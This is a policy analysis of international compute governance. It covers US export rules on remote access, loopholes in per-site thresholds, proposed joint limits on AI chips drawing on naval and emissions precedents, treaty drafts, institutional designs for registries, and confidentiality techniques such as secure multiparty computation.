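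Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 3,000 H100s to a Singaporean cloud company, which rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The operator's customer list includes only the Singaporean company. But the rule covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask the cloud company about its customers, and whoever sells the operator more chips has to ask the operator. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. The Chinese company may not appear in any rental contract, so the operator would need to know what its customer is working on.

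Sellers must keep this information available for BIS, but operators don't have to regularly report their totals to the agency. BIS will learn the most about sites that apply for licences. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

BIS may have made operators less likely to answer honestly about their customers. It now interprets its 2023 rules as having always covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, and advises anyone who broke them to come forward. An operator that reports its customers accurately could therefore be admitting to several years of violations. BIS's authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A well-advised operator might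 prefer to wait for a court to decide whether BIS already has that power.

#### What the threshold misses

The 12 million TPP figure is a licensing threshold, not a cap on how much compute a Chinese company may use. It applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, and nobody has to add up what one customer rents from different operators. If 100 unconnected data centres had 2,000 H100s each, a Chinese developer could rent 700 at every site. It would stay under 12 million TPP at each site and would not be any site's main user, but it would have 70,000 H100s with a total TPP of 1.1 billion. That is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries to import under ordinary licences.

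Using all 70,000 for one training run would be difficult, and connecting the sites closely enough to do so might make them count as linked data centres under the rule. The developer would not need to connect the sites to run inference or many smaller experiments.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees, are also exempt. A company such as ByteDance could rent any number of chips without this licence if it used them only for recommendations and the required online report was filed. BIS can argue that a shopping site's suggestions pose little military risk, but the exemption makes the count depend on how the chips are used. A company could use the same H100s to recommend videos in March and train a language model in April. It would then need a licence, but the rule could be enforced only if someone noticed the change.

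A limit per customer would cover compute rented across the 100 data centres, provided that operators reported their large customers to a common register. The United States could require this from sellers and operators that depend on American chips. It would have more trouble getting reports from a data centre that buys from Huawei, since neither Huawei nor its customers have any reason to report to the US government. Other governments can require reports from sites on their territory, as Malaysia plans to, but each would see only what the developer rents there.

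None of these rules limits how much compute the United States can acquire. The Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their compute at home set a minimum for the American share, and the cap on sales to China rises with American purchases. Other governments have little reason to report their full holdings to a country that limits their compute but not its own.

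## Setting a joint limit for several countries and companies

The United States set the American quotas for other countries. A joint limit would bind the countries that agreed to it, including those with the most chips. Governments have not negotiated one for compute, and the best-known treaty drafts mostly limit single training runs or clusters. Older agreements on warships and carbon emissions did limit totals, and their history helps show what can go wrong.

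### Five forms of limit

| Form | What the parties must measure | Who gains most | How a party could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each stock | Every chip, old and new | Parties well below their ceilings | Leave chips out of the first declaration |
| Ceiling on yearly purchases | New deliveries | Parties that already have a lot | Buy heavily before the limit starts |
| Fixed ratios between parties | Everyone's stock on the same day | Whoever has the largest share | Switch to hardware that the ratio doesn't cover |
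| Cap on world chip production | Factory output | Present owners and rich buyers | Make chips just outside the definition |
| Tradable allowances | Stocks, and who owns each allowance | Rich buyers, and anyone who receives too many allowances | Exaggerate past holdings to get more allowances |

Renting from a country outside the agreement would get round the first three unless the accounts assigned compute to its user.

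A ceiling on purchases is the easiest to start because it doesn't need an accurate opening count. Suppose one country has 5 million H100-equivalents and another has 500,000, and each may buy 500,000 a year. After two years, ignoring retirements, they have 6 million and 1.5 million. The gap is still 4.5 million, but the larger country now has four times as much compute instead of ten. If chips last five years, a purchase limit that stays in place long enough also limits the total stock, and both countries eventually settle at 2.5 million.

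A cap on production needs the fewest inspectors, since only a few factories make advanced AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each receive a production quota and divide it among their manufacturers. They take the idea from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs, and from the oil producers' group OPEC. The drug agency can take away a manufacturer's licence, but OPEC has little power over its members, who have often pumped more oil than they agreed to. An agreement among governments about chips would be more like OPEC. Chinese factories would also have to take part, or their output would grow while everyone else's was capped.

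A production cap doesn't determine who gets the chips. If chips become scarce, the largest cloud companies can outbid universities and poorer countries, so Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose quotas for individual buyers. The cap would need to count processing power as well as the number of chips, because a manufacturer limited to a million chips would make each one as fast as possible.

### Ratios and the naval treaties

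The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known example of limits set by a ratio. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the first three was 5:5:3. The governments exchanged inventories of their ships, and the treaty listed the ones they had to scrap.

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. The Japanese government settled for 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications at several Pacific bases, including Guam and Hong Kong. That promise made it safer for Japan to accept a smaller fleet, because the American and British navies would find it harder to fight near Japan. A country that accepts a low compute ratio might also want something other than compute in return.

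The battleship limits largely held for fourteen years, but the treaty was much weaker on cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons without limiting how many a navy could build, so navies built more of them, many very close to the limit. The London treaty of 1930 added total limits on cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan. Some builders also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded 11,000 tons. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it was leaving the system, and the limits expired two years later.

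The cruiser clause had the same flaw as a rule that limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. The battleship clause avoided this flaw by combining a ratio with fixed limits on each country's total tonnage. A ratio alone would let everyone grow together, as the American rule on H200 sales to China does.

### Allowances and emissions trading

In a cap-and-trade system, an authority sets a total limit, issues allowances that add up to it and lets companies trade them. The European Union has run one for carbon emissions since 2005. Governments had little reliable data at first and issued too many allowances. The price fell from about €30 a tonne in April 2006, when the first verified emissions figures came out, to almost zero by the end of 2007. A recession then helped create a surplus of around 2 billion allowances by 2013, when the price was under €5.

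The system recovered after governments tightened the total and, from 2019, began withdrawing spare allowances. The price of an allowance briefly passed €100 in 2023. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005, although cheaper renewable power and slow growth explain part of the fall. A compute limit based on today's public estimates could repeat the first mistake, because those for some developers are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

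Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply the idea to AI. Their main aims are to save energy and help small companies compete. They reject a cap on all computing for AI development as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research", and would issue allowances only for the power that companies use in inference. They describe two ways to hand out free allowances. "Grandfathering" gives a company

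A = γ × H

where H is its past use and γ is a fraction below 1 that shrinks the allowance over time. "Benchmarking", which they prefer, gives it

A = O × B × C

where O is how much the company produces, B is the amount of the limited resource that an efficient producer would need per unit, and C is an adjustment for special cases. In their AI version, O is the number of operations a company performs and B is the power an efficient company needs for each one.

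Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company facing a price for allowances will use less compute than it otherwise would. The proof treats the company's allowance as fixed, but under benchmarking the allowance grows with the amount of computing. If the benchmark grants 10 units of power for a job and an efficient company needs only 8, each extra job leaves it 2 units to sell, which gives it a reason to do more computing. Benchmarking rewards efficiency, but keeping the total down would require something like grandfathering.

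Trading also suits carbon better than compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter to the climate if one company buys all the allowances. If one company bought all the compute allowances, it would have all the compute, which is one outcome people want a limit to prevent. A compute market would therefore need a maximum number of allowances for each buyer. Letting buyers save unused allowances would also be a problem, because a country could collect them for years and then suddenly expand its compute.

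### What the treaty drafts limit

Four proposals give figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *How to not build AGI* is a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a figure for training runs mainly as an example. The thresholds below come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, with speeds converted into H100s.

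| Proposal | Forbidden training run | Forbidden speed | Licence or monitoring starts at | Limit on total stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | None | No figure | Production and buyer quotas, without figures |
| MIRI draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | None | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100s | Optional limit on yearly production, without a figure |
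| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10,000 H100s | 10^25 operations, or 100 H100s | None |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 100,000 H100s | 10^25 operations, or 1,000 H100s | None |

The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^27 is about the size of today's frontier runs, so it would stop developers from using more compute than they do now. A limit of 10^24 was slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. Many of those models are public, which is why the MIRI draft separately limits further training of them.

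None of the four gives a figure for the total compute that a country or company may have. A million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could complete about twelve runs of 10^27 operations in a year, or more than 12,000 runs of 10^24. Aguirre's speed limit applies to each AI system, so a company could operate ten systems, each at the maximum speed.

According to the appendixes of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total would include the compute used for any other model that helped produce its training data. A developer therefore couldn't train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and report only the smaller run. But attempts the developer discards wouldn't count, so it could still use a great deal of compute on experiments.

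A limit on stocks would also be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without in-chip meters or cryptographic proofs of training. Ansari finds that the international proposals depend on these tools and that nobody has yet made them good enough.

### Gathering the chips instead

The MIRI draft relies on controlling how people use chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Smaller groups could stay where they are as long as nobody linked them together. At half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored group could start a forbidden run but would take a very long time to finish it.

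Each country would have 120 days to find its chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The notes also describe a gradual version, in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and sites above 10,000 over the next 30 days. That would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give governments more time to hide smaller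 sites.

This approach lets hospitals and businesses keep using existing AI models and lets a country have as many chips as it likes. Its weakness is that a country that expels the inspectors still has its chips. It could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days with a million H100s, or about 290 days with 100,000. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken the agreement, but how long other countries have to react depends largely on how many chips it has.

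An optional clause in the draft would let the agreement's leading members limit yearly chip production to what is needed for replacing old chips and for modest growth, so that nobody could build up a large reserve and then leave. The clause contains no figure, but it is the closest the draft comes to an aggregate limit.

### Dividing a total among five parties

Suppose three states and two companies have 10 million H100-equivalents between them and agree to a joint limit of 12 million. The states' figures leave out the two companies' chips, so no chip is counted twice. The table compares three ways to set the ceilings, in millions of H100-equivalents.

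| Party | Starting stock | Equal | Proportional | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| State B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| State C | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Company X | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Company Y | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

With equal ceilings, State A would have to give up 1.6 million and Company X 600,000, while State C could grow almost fivefold if it could afford the chips. Proportional ceilings would let every party grow by 20%, but State A's increase of 800,000 would be larger than State C's entire allowance. Freezing every party's stock would leave the remaining 2 million under the joint limit unused.

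The result also depends on who counts as a party. If both companies are based in State A, the state and its companies together hold 8 million of the original 10 million. Equal ceilings would give them three of the five accounts, or 7.2 million. If Company X then split into two legally separate firms, there would be six accounts of 2 million each, and State A and its companies would get 8 million. A safer method is to set national ceilings first and let each government divide its own among its companies. With equal national ceilings of 4 million, State A and its companies would have to cut their compute in half, and splitting a company would not raise their combined limit.

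Proportional and frozen ceilings both reward buying compute before the official count. If State B doubled its stock to 3 million before the count, its proportional ceiling would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million, and State A's would fall from 4.8 million to 4.2 million. The world's compute doubles or triples every year, so a slow negotiation would give every party time to try this. Negotiators could base the ceilings on stocks at a date before the talks began, but they would have to rely on sales records and outside estimates instead of a count.

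### Why a fixed limit loosens

An unchanged limit allows more capable AI every year, for two reasons. The first is better hardware, which matters if the limit is in chips, megawatts or money. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a company limited to a million chips could more than double its compute by replacing H100s with these chips. Estimates cited by Sastry and colleagues imply that a dollar buys 32% to 41% more computing speed each year. A limit in H100-equivalents or TPP avoids this, though cheaper hardware still makes an illegal cluster more affordable and easier to hide.

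The second reason is better algorithms, which no unit for measuring hardware can account for. The MIRI draft uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. That rate is an average over past years, and it may be too low now that AI does part of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

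| Years after the limit starts | What 1 million H100-equivalents could do, in terms of the starting methods | Ceiling that would keep capability the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 3 million | 333,000 |
| 2 | 9 million | 111,000 |
| 3 | 27 million | 37,000 |

If the threefold rate held, a party whose ceiling stayed at a million could do more training after three years than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could have done with the methods of that time. After ten years, an unchanged limit would be about 59,000 times looser. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, so its thresholds would have to fall repeatedly.

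Limiting compute might also slow algorithmic progress, but probably not by enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements and found that a cap of just 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. But those improvements were made by people. AI systems that do research need a lot of compute to run, so a limit might slow them more than this result suggests.

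The MIRI draft would ban research that makes AI more capable and have governments monitor the people able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands of them. Its writers accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor those instead. Even supporters of a compute limit could reasonably find the ban harder to accept.

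#### How to lower it

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts review the threshold regularly, and that regulators have the power to change it quickly. They also suggest using capability tests, so that the threshold would fall if a new model matched an older one's scores with half the compute. This ties the limit to evidence, though a developer could hide its most efficient methods to keep the limit high. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that it is hard to plan the cuts far ahead because the known relationships between compute and performance assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

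A schedule fixed in advance would be more predictable. The European Union lowers its emissions limit this way, by a little over 4% of a fixed baseline each year. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, a compute limit would have to fall by 67% a year.

Cuts on that scale are much harder for stocks than for training runs. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that bought nothing would lose about 20% of its stock in the first year. To reach a 67% cut in that year, it would also have to switch off or destroy working chips equal to 47% of its original stock. Lowering a limit on training runs doesn't require destroying any hardware, but smaller runs fit in smaller buildings, which are harder to find. A workable compromise may be to lower the training limit often and the stock limit slowly, using the stock limit mainly to preserve time for a response.

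### Why rivals might agree

A country that is behind can object that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. If everyone stopped acquiring compute today, American companies would keep at least three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies would keep between about 5% and 14%, depending on how much was smuggled.

One reply is that the gap might otherwise widen. If both sides doubled their stocks, the American lead would double too. China could reject this reply if it expected its own chip production to catch up, because it would then gain by waiting.

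Access to chips is a more concrete incentive. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally trade chips with one another, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. For China, membership could end the export controls that now restrict its purchases. But a strict freeze would weaken this incentive, because a country whose stock can't grow needs new chips only as replacements. To make access worth having, negotiators would have to let the trailing country's stock grow somewhat. The incentive also weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

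Countries with almost no compute would lose most from a freeze. Harithas similarly criticizes the American quotas, which restricted countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates just as they were planning to expand. Countries with almost no compute could receive a minimum allowance, or guaranteed use of compute at monitored sites elsewhere. Guaranteed use would be cheaper for them, but they would depend on the host country to keep its promise.

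Under a joint limit, the United States would give up a lead that it has spent heavily to gain, and the MIRI draft lists this among the drawbacks of its proposal. But according to the draft, the lead is only about six months. If the danger comes from the technology itself, a lead that short gives little protection, and the United States might do better to trade it for a limit on everyone.

That argument depends on leaders believing in the danger. The draft says that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. A leader who thinks advanced AI will mostly bring military and economic power has good reason to refuse, whatever formula is used to divide the chips.

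Leaders have accepted large cuts before. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But their arsenals were roughly similar in size to begin with, so equal limits favoured neither side much. The United States and China are far from equal in compute, so the unequal naval ratios are a closer but less encouraging precedent.

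Deep cuts also make cheating more rewarding. If two countries have 5 million H100-equivalents each and one hides another 200,000, it gains a 4% advantage. If both cut their stocks to 400,000, the same hidden chips give it 50% more than its rival. Two secret sites could hold 100,000 each, and inspectors can't yet rule out sites of that size. The parties could therefore accept a freeze or a limit on growth with the checks possible today, but a deep reduction would need much better ones.

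## Who would run the system and who would see the data

Countries that agree on a joint limit need somebody to combine their accounts, and whoever does this will hold figures that rival governments and companies would want to see. A treaty agency, a group of chip-supplying states, the United States and China together, or a private registry could do it. Whichever they choose, national governments would probably collect most of the data, because they can legally require companies and local authorities to report.

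### How nuclear accounts reach the IAEA

A power plant or laboratory records its own nuclear material and reports to a national authority, which compiles the country's accounts and sends them to the IAEA for its inspectors to check. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which keeps joint accounts for the member states.

Compute accounts could follow the same route, with every data centre operator reporting to its national authority, whether a hyperscaler, a university or a US state. Provinces and US states aren't parties to such treaties, so a national law would have to bind them as well as companies. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, the United States passed such a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

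In the earlier example of a country with 70,000 H100-equivalents, the provincial government would report its 2,000, the national laboratory its 3,000 and the company its 65,000, all to the same office. The province could ask that office for the total compute on its territory, but it would not report separately to the agency, because the agency might then count the same chips twice.

Pooling the national accounts can reveal errors that a government couldn't find in its own records, because several governments should know about the same chips. For the 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian data centre, Malaysia would report the site, Singapore the owner and China the user. If Malaysia lists a Chinese developer as using all 10,000 and China reports only 4,000 there, at least one report is wrong or incomplete.

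An agency could instead check only whether each country's regulator does its job. Belfield compares the IAEA model with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of aviation. Certifying jurisdictions would need fewer inspectors and intrude less on companies, but it would work badly if the government itself were hiding chips.

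### Four designs

| | Treaty agency | Supplier club | US–China arrangement | Private registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | Chip-making states and partners | Two states | Companies, or a non-profit's board |
| Legal powers | Inspections that members must accept | Members' own export laws | Whatever the two allow each other | Contracts |
| Funding | Contributions from members | Members' existing budgets | Each side pays its own inspectors | Fees or deposits |
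| Voting | Majority or vetoes, depending on the treaty | Usually consensus | Either side can refuse | Board or company vote |
| Speed | Several years or more | Months for a simple version | Depends on two leaders | Months, if companies are willing |
| Left out | States that don't join | China and most buyers | Everyone else, including Taiwan | Secret state holdings; makers that refuse |

### A treaty agency

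The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for an agency. A Coalition Technical Body would hold the chip registers and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would sit above it, and the council's members, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. The council would appoint a director-general to a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training thresholds, or the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the council approved it.

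The draft compares the council to the IAEA's board. But that board has 35 members and normally decides by majority, whereas the council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The arrangement is closer to a bilateral deal with an agency attached. Washington and Beijing might accept it because neither could be outvoted.

The same rule could let either country block inspections of its own territory. The council approves "challenge inspections", which are visits to suspicious sites, and apparently needs consensus to do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries continue their own intelligence work.

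Other states could attend some of the council's discussions and see sensitive information, but only if the council invited them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a state. One proposal is to copy the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

Building an international agency takes years. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) counts seven years from the first American proposals for international nuclear control in 1946 to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Governments then took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another year to bring it into force. Even if the world's compute only doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during three years of negotiation.

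The agency also started small. According to Belfield, its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding. A compute agency could likewise begin with the largest data centres, but the hidden stocks it would eventually have to find would grow in the meantime.

### A club of suppliers

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would start with the countries that make the chips. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety standards. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the nuclear exports that countries without IAEA safeguards can receive. A country that broke the rules could keep its existing chips but would fall behind as they aged.

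The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run most of the system together. They would begin with the chip registry described earlier and share limited, aggregated information about data centres and large cloud jobs. Buyers would have little say, and Belfield expects some, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent rules that limit their access. Belfield also thinks the accompanying agency would be more likely to consist of American allies than to include China.

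Even allies may object. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission as saying that the Biden administration's executive order on AI contributed to "reinforcing American dominance". Voting rules also matter. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export-control group, decides by consensus, which has let Russia block updates to its control lists since 2022.

A club of this kind already exists for supply chains. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and by summer 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On November 15, 2026, ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed that protecting sensitive AI technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chain cooperation and security.

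The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not create a chip registry, require reporting or limit anyone's compute. Business Today reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expects members to share information on where supply chains need to diversify. That information would help a government find a second supplier for a component, but it wouldn't establish how many chips anyone has.

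The list of signatories is also poorly suited to counting chips. It includes Singapore, South Korea and Japan but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, although both belong to Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not list Malaysia among the members. It also quotes Helberg saying that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", so he probably would not welcome a joint limit.

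One Pax Silica project, "Pax Pass", could still be useful. It would give trusted partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama faster processing in return for advance approval and cargo checks. If those checks recorded serial numbers, a registry could use the records, though they would not cover goods shipped by other routes.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear treaties themselves, without a separate agency. The two governments carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. A similar agreement on compute would need only two parties, the United States and China, to cover the home countries of most leading AI developers.

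A system run by two governments would also leave gaps that missile treaties didn't have. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia, where neither government has the right to send inspectors. The two governments would also be making rules about chips that mostly come from Taiwan, which would have no part in the negotiations.

The two countries have begun talking about AI, though not about compute totals. At their Washington summit in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name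 for AI.)

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

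The two sides could use the dialogue to exchange national compute totals without inspectors, and each could check the other's figure against its own intelligence. Trump doesn't seem interested. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### A registry outside government

A company-run registry could start soonest, because a few firms already have records of most chips. The non-profit registry described earlier could pay for itself with the return on its deposits. If manufacturers sold 5 million chips in a year at $40,000 each, the 5% deposits would total $10 billion. A 3% return would be $300 million a year, about twice what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022.

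Funding from manufacturers would not give a non-profit the power to enter a building, fine a company or question a defence ministry. A manufacturer that disliked the rules could leave, and those that stayed would be paying for a system their competitor avoided. A non-profit would therefore be more useful as a contractor. Governments could pass laws requiring companies to report, and hire the non-profit to run the database.

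### Who may read the records

The non-profit's designers would make the whole registry public by default. They point out that the owners of internet addresses are already on public record, and that the IAEA publishes a database of the world's power reactors. Public records would let journalists and researchers look for false entries, as reporters have done in smuggling cases. But the reactor database is much less sensitive than a chip registry would be. The closer equivalent is countries' detailed reports on their nuclear material, which the IAEA keeps confidential. If every chip sale became public within a week, a company's rivals could follow its expansion almost as it happened.

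If governments shared their data, Malaysia could find out who imports Nvidia chips, which it doesn't know now. US law keeps exporters' filings confidential unless officials decide that the national interest requires disclosure, so the US government would need to make that decision or change the law. A government might also pass the figures to its own companies or lose them to hackers. Letting each government see full entries only for chips on its territory and for its own companies' chips abroad would prevent much of the damage.

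Researchers could have supervised access, as they do with confidential US census records. They would apply with a stated purpose, work on a secure system and publish only results that do not reveal any single company's holdings. This would let groups such as Epoch AI test their estimates against the real numbers.

Publishing only national totals gives companies less protection when a country has few of them. If two companies own nearly all of a country's chips, each can subtract its own from the total and closely estimate the other's. Delaying publication helps, but it makes the figures less useful. When compute doubles every year, a six-month-old total is about 30% below the current one.

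Past fights over inspection suggest that companies will resist even limited access. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Bernabei and colleagues cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI get into a suspect's iPhone. Counting chips is less intrusive than either, because an inspector checking serial numbers in randomly chosen racks doesn't need to see a model, its data or its code.

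### Checking a total without seeing the parts

Companies could also use secure multiparty computation to prove that they are under a joint limit without revealing their individual holdings. Researchers at Boston University have used this method to add up pay data from dozens of employers.

Suppose companies X, Y and Z hold 4 million, 1.5 million and 0.5 million H100-equivalents, and their country's ceiling is 7 million. In units of 100,000, they hold 40, 15 and 5, and the ceiling is 70. All sums keep only their last three digits, so 1,015 becomes 15.

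First, each company splits its number into three pieces. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the pieces add up to the right number. X picks 312 and 905, then needs 823, because the three add up to 2,040, which becomes 40. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two companies.

| Company and its secret number | Piece held by X | Piece held by Y | Piece held by Z |
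|---|---|---|---|
| X: 40 | 312 | 905 | 823 |
| Y: 15 | 648 | 77 | 290 |
| Z: 5 | 451 | 236 | 318 |
| Sum of the column, last three digits | 411 | 218 | 431 |

Y learns nothing about X's 40 from the 905 it received from X, because any three-digit number was equally likely. Even if Y and Z share the numbers X sent them, they can't work out the 40 without the 312 that X kept.

If the companies published their column sums, anyone could add 411, 218 and 431 to get 1,060, which becomes 60, the correct total. But knowing the total would reveal too much. X could subtract its own 40 and learn that its rivals have 20 together, and Y and Z could combine their numbers to work out X's exactly.

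If the companies want to learn only whether their total is over the ceiling of 70, they keep the column sums secret. X subtracts 70 from its sum, leaving 341. On a three-digit counter, the three sums would now add up to 990, which stands for −10 because counting back ten from 000 gives 990. The total is therefore 10 below the ceiling, but nobody can see this yet.

The companies' computers then jointly test whether the hidden number is above zero. They convert it to binary digits and compare the digits one at a time, keeping every intermediate result split into random-looking pieces. The companies combine the pieces only for the final answer, which here is "no". If Y had 30 instead of 15, the hidden number would be 5 and the answer would be "yes".

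Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. From a "no", Y and Z can tell that X has at most 50. If anyone could repeat the test with different ceilings, ten well-chosen tests would be enough to find any total between 0 and 999. The rules would therefore have to fix the ceiling and the test dates in advance.

The method can't detect a false input. Suppose X enters 40 but really has 60, which makes the true total 80. The computers correctly add 40, 15 and 5 and report that the companies are under the ceiling. The secrecy makes this harder to notice, because nobody else can see X's figure and question it.

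As a partial remedy, each company could first lock its chip list with a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the list secret but prevents the company from changing it later. The company would then prove that the number it entered matches the list, and inspectors could open random entries and look for the chips. These checks would catch a company that listed chips it didn't have or entered a number lower than its list, but not one that left chips off the list.

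Adding up compute totals often doesn't require secure computation. A national authority that already has every company's figures can add them up itself. Secure computation is worth the extra effort when the parties don't trust any single body with all the figures, as when rival states or competing companies share a limit.

### Military sites and target lists

The IAEA's rules are a weak precedent for military compute. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and exclude their military sites. Copying that arrangement would exempt the military chips of the two countries that matter most.

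A compromise would be to count chips when they leave the factory and let a government assign some to "undisclosed sites". Its partners could check that the disclosed and undisclosed chips add up to the number delivered, without learning where the undisclosed ones went. They could also cap the undisclosed share at, say, 5%. But for a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, 5% is 500,000, enough to finish a training run the size of today's largest in about two months.

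A full list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them. The MIRI draft treats this partly as an advantage, since chips gathered in a few known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, and the threat may deter it from trying. A government that fears attack for other reasons will see the list as a danger. Keeping the list secret would partly address this concern. Under START, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement.

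Secrecy would do little to hide the largest data centres, which are visible in satellite images and which Epoch AI already maps. It would protect smaller sites and, more importantly, the names of the users at each site. Public totals by country or province don't need to identify smaller sites or users.

### Competition law

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They base this mainly on the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly backing Amodei's pacing essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune,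 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

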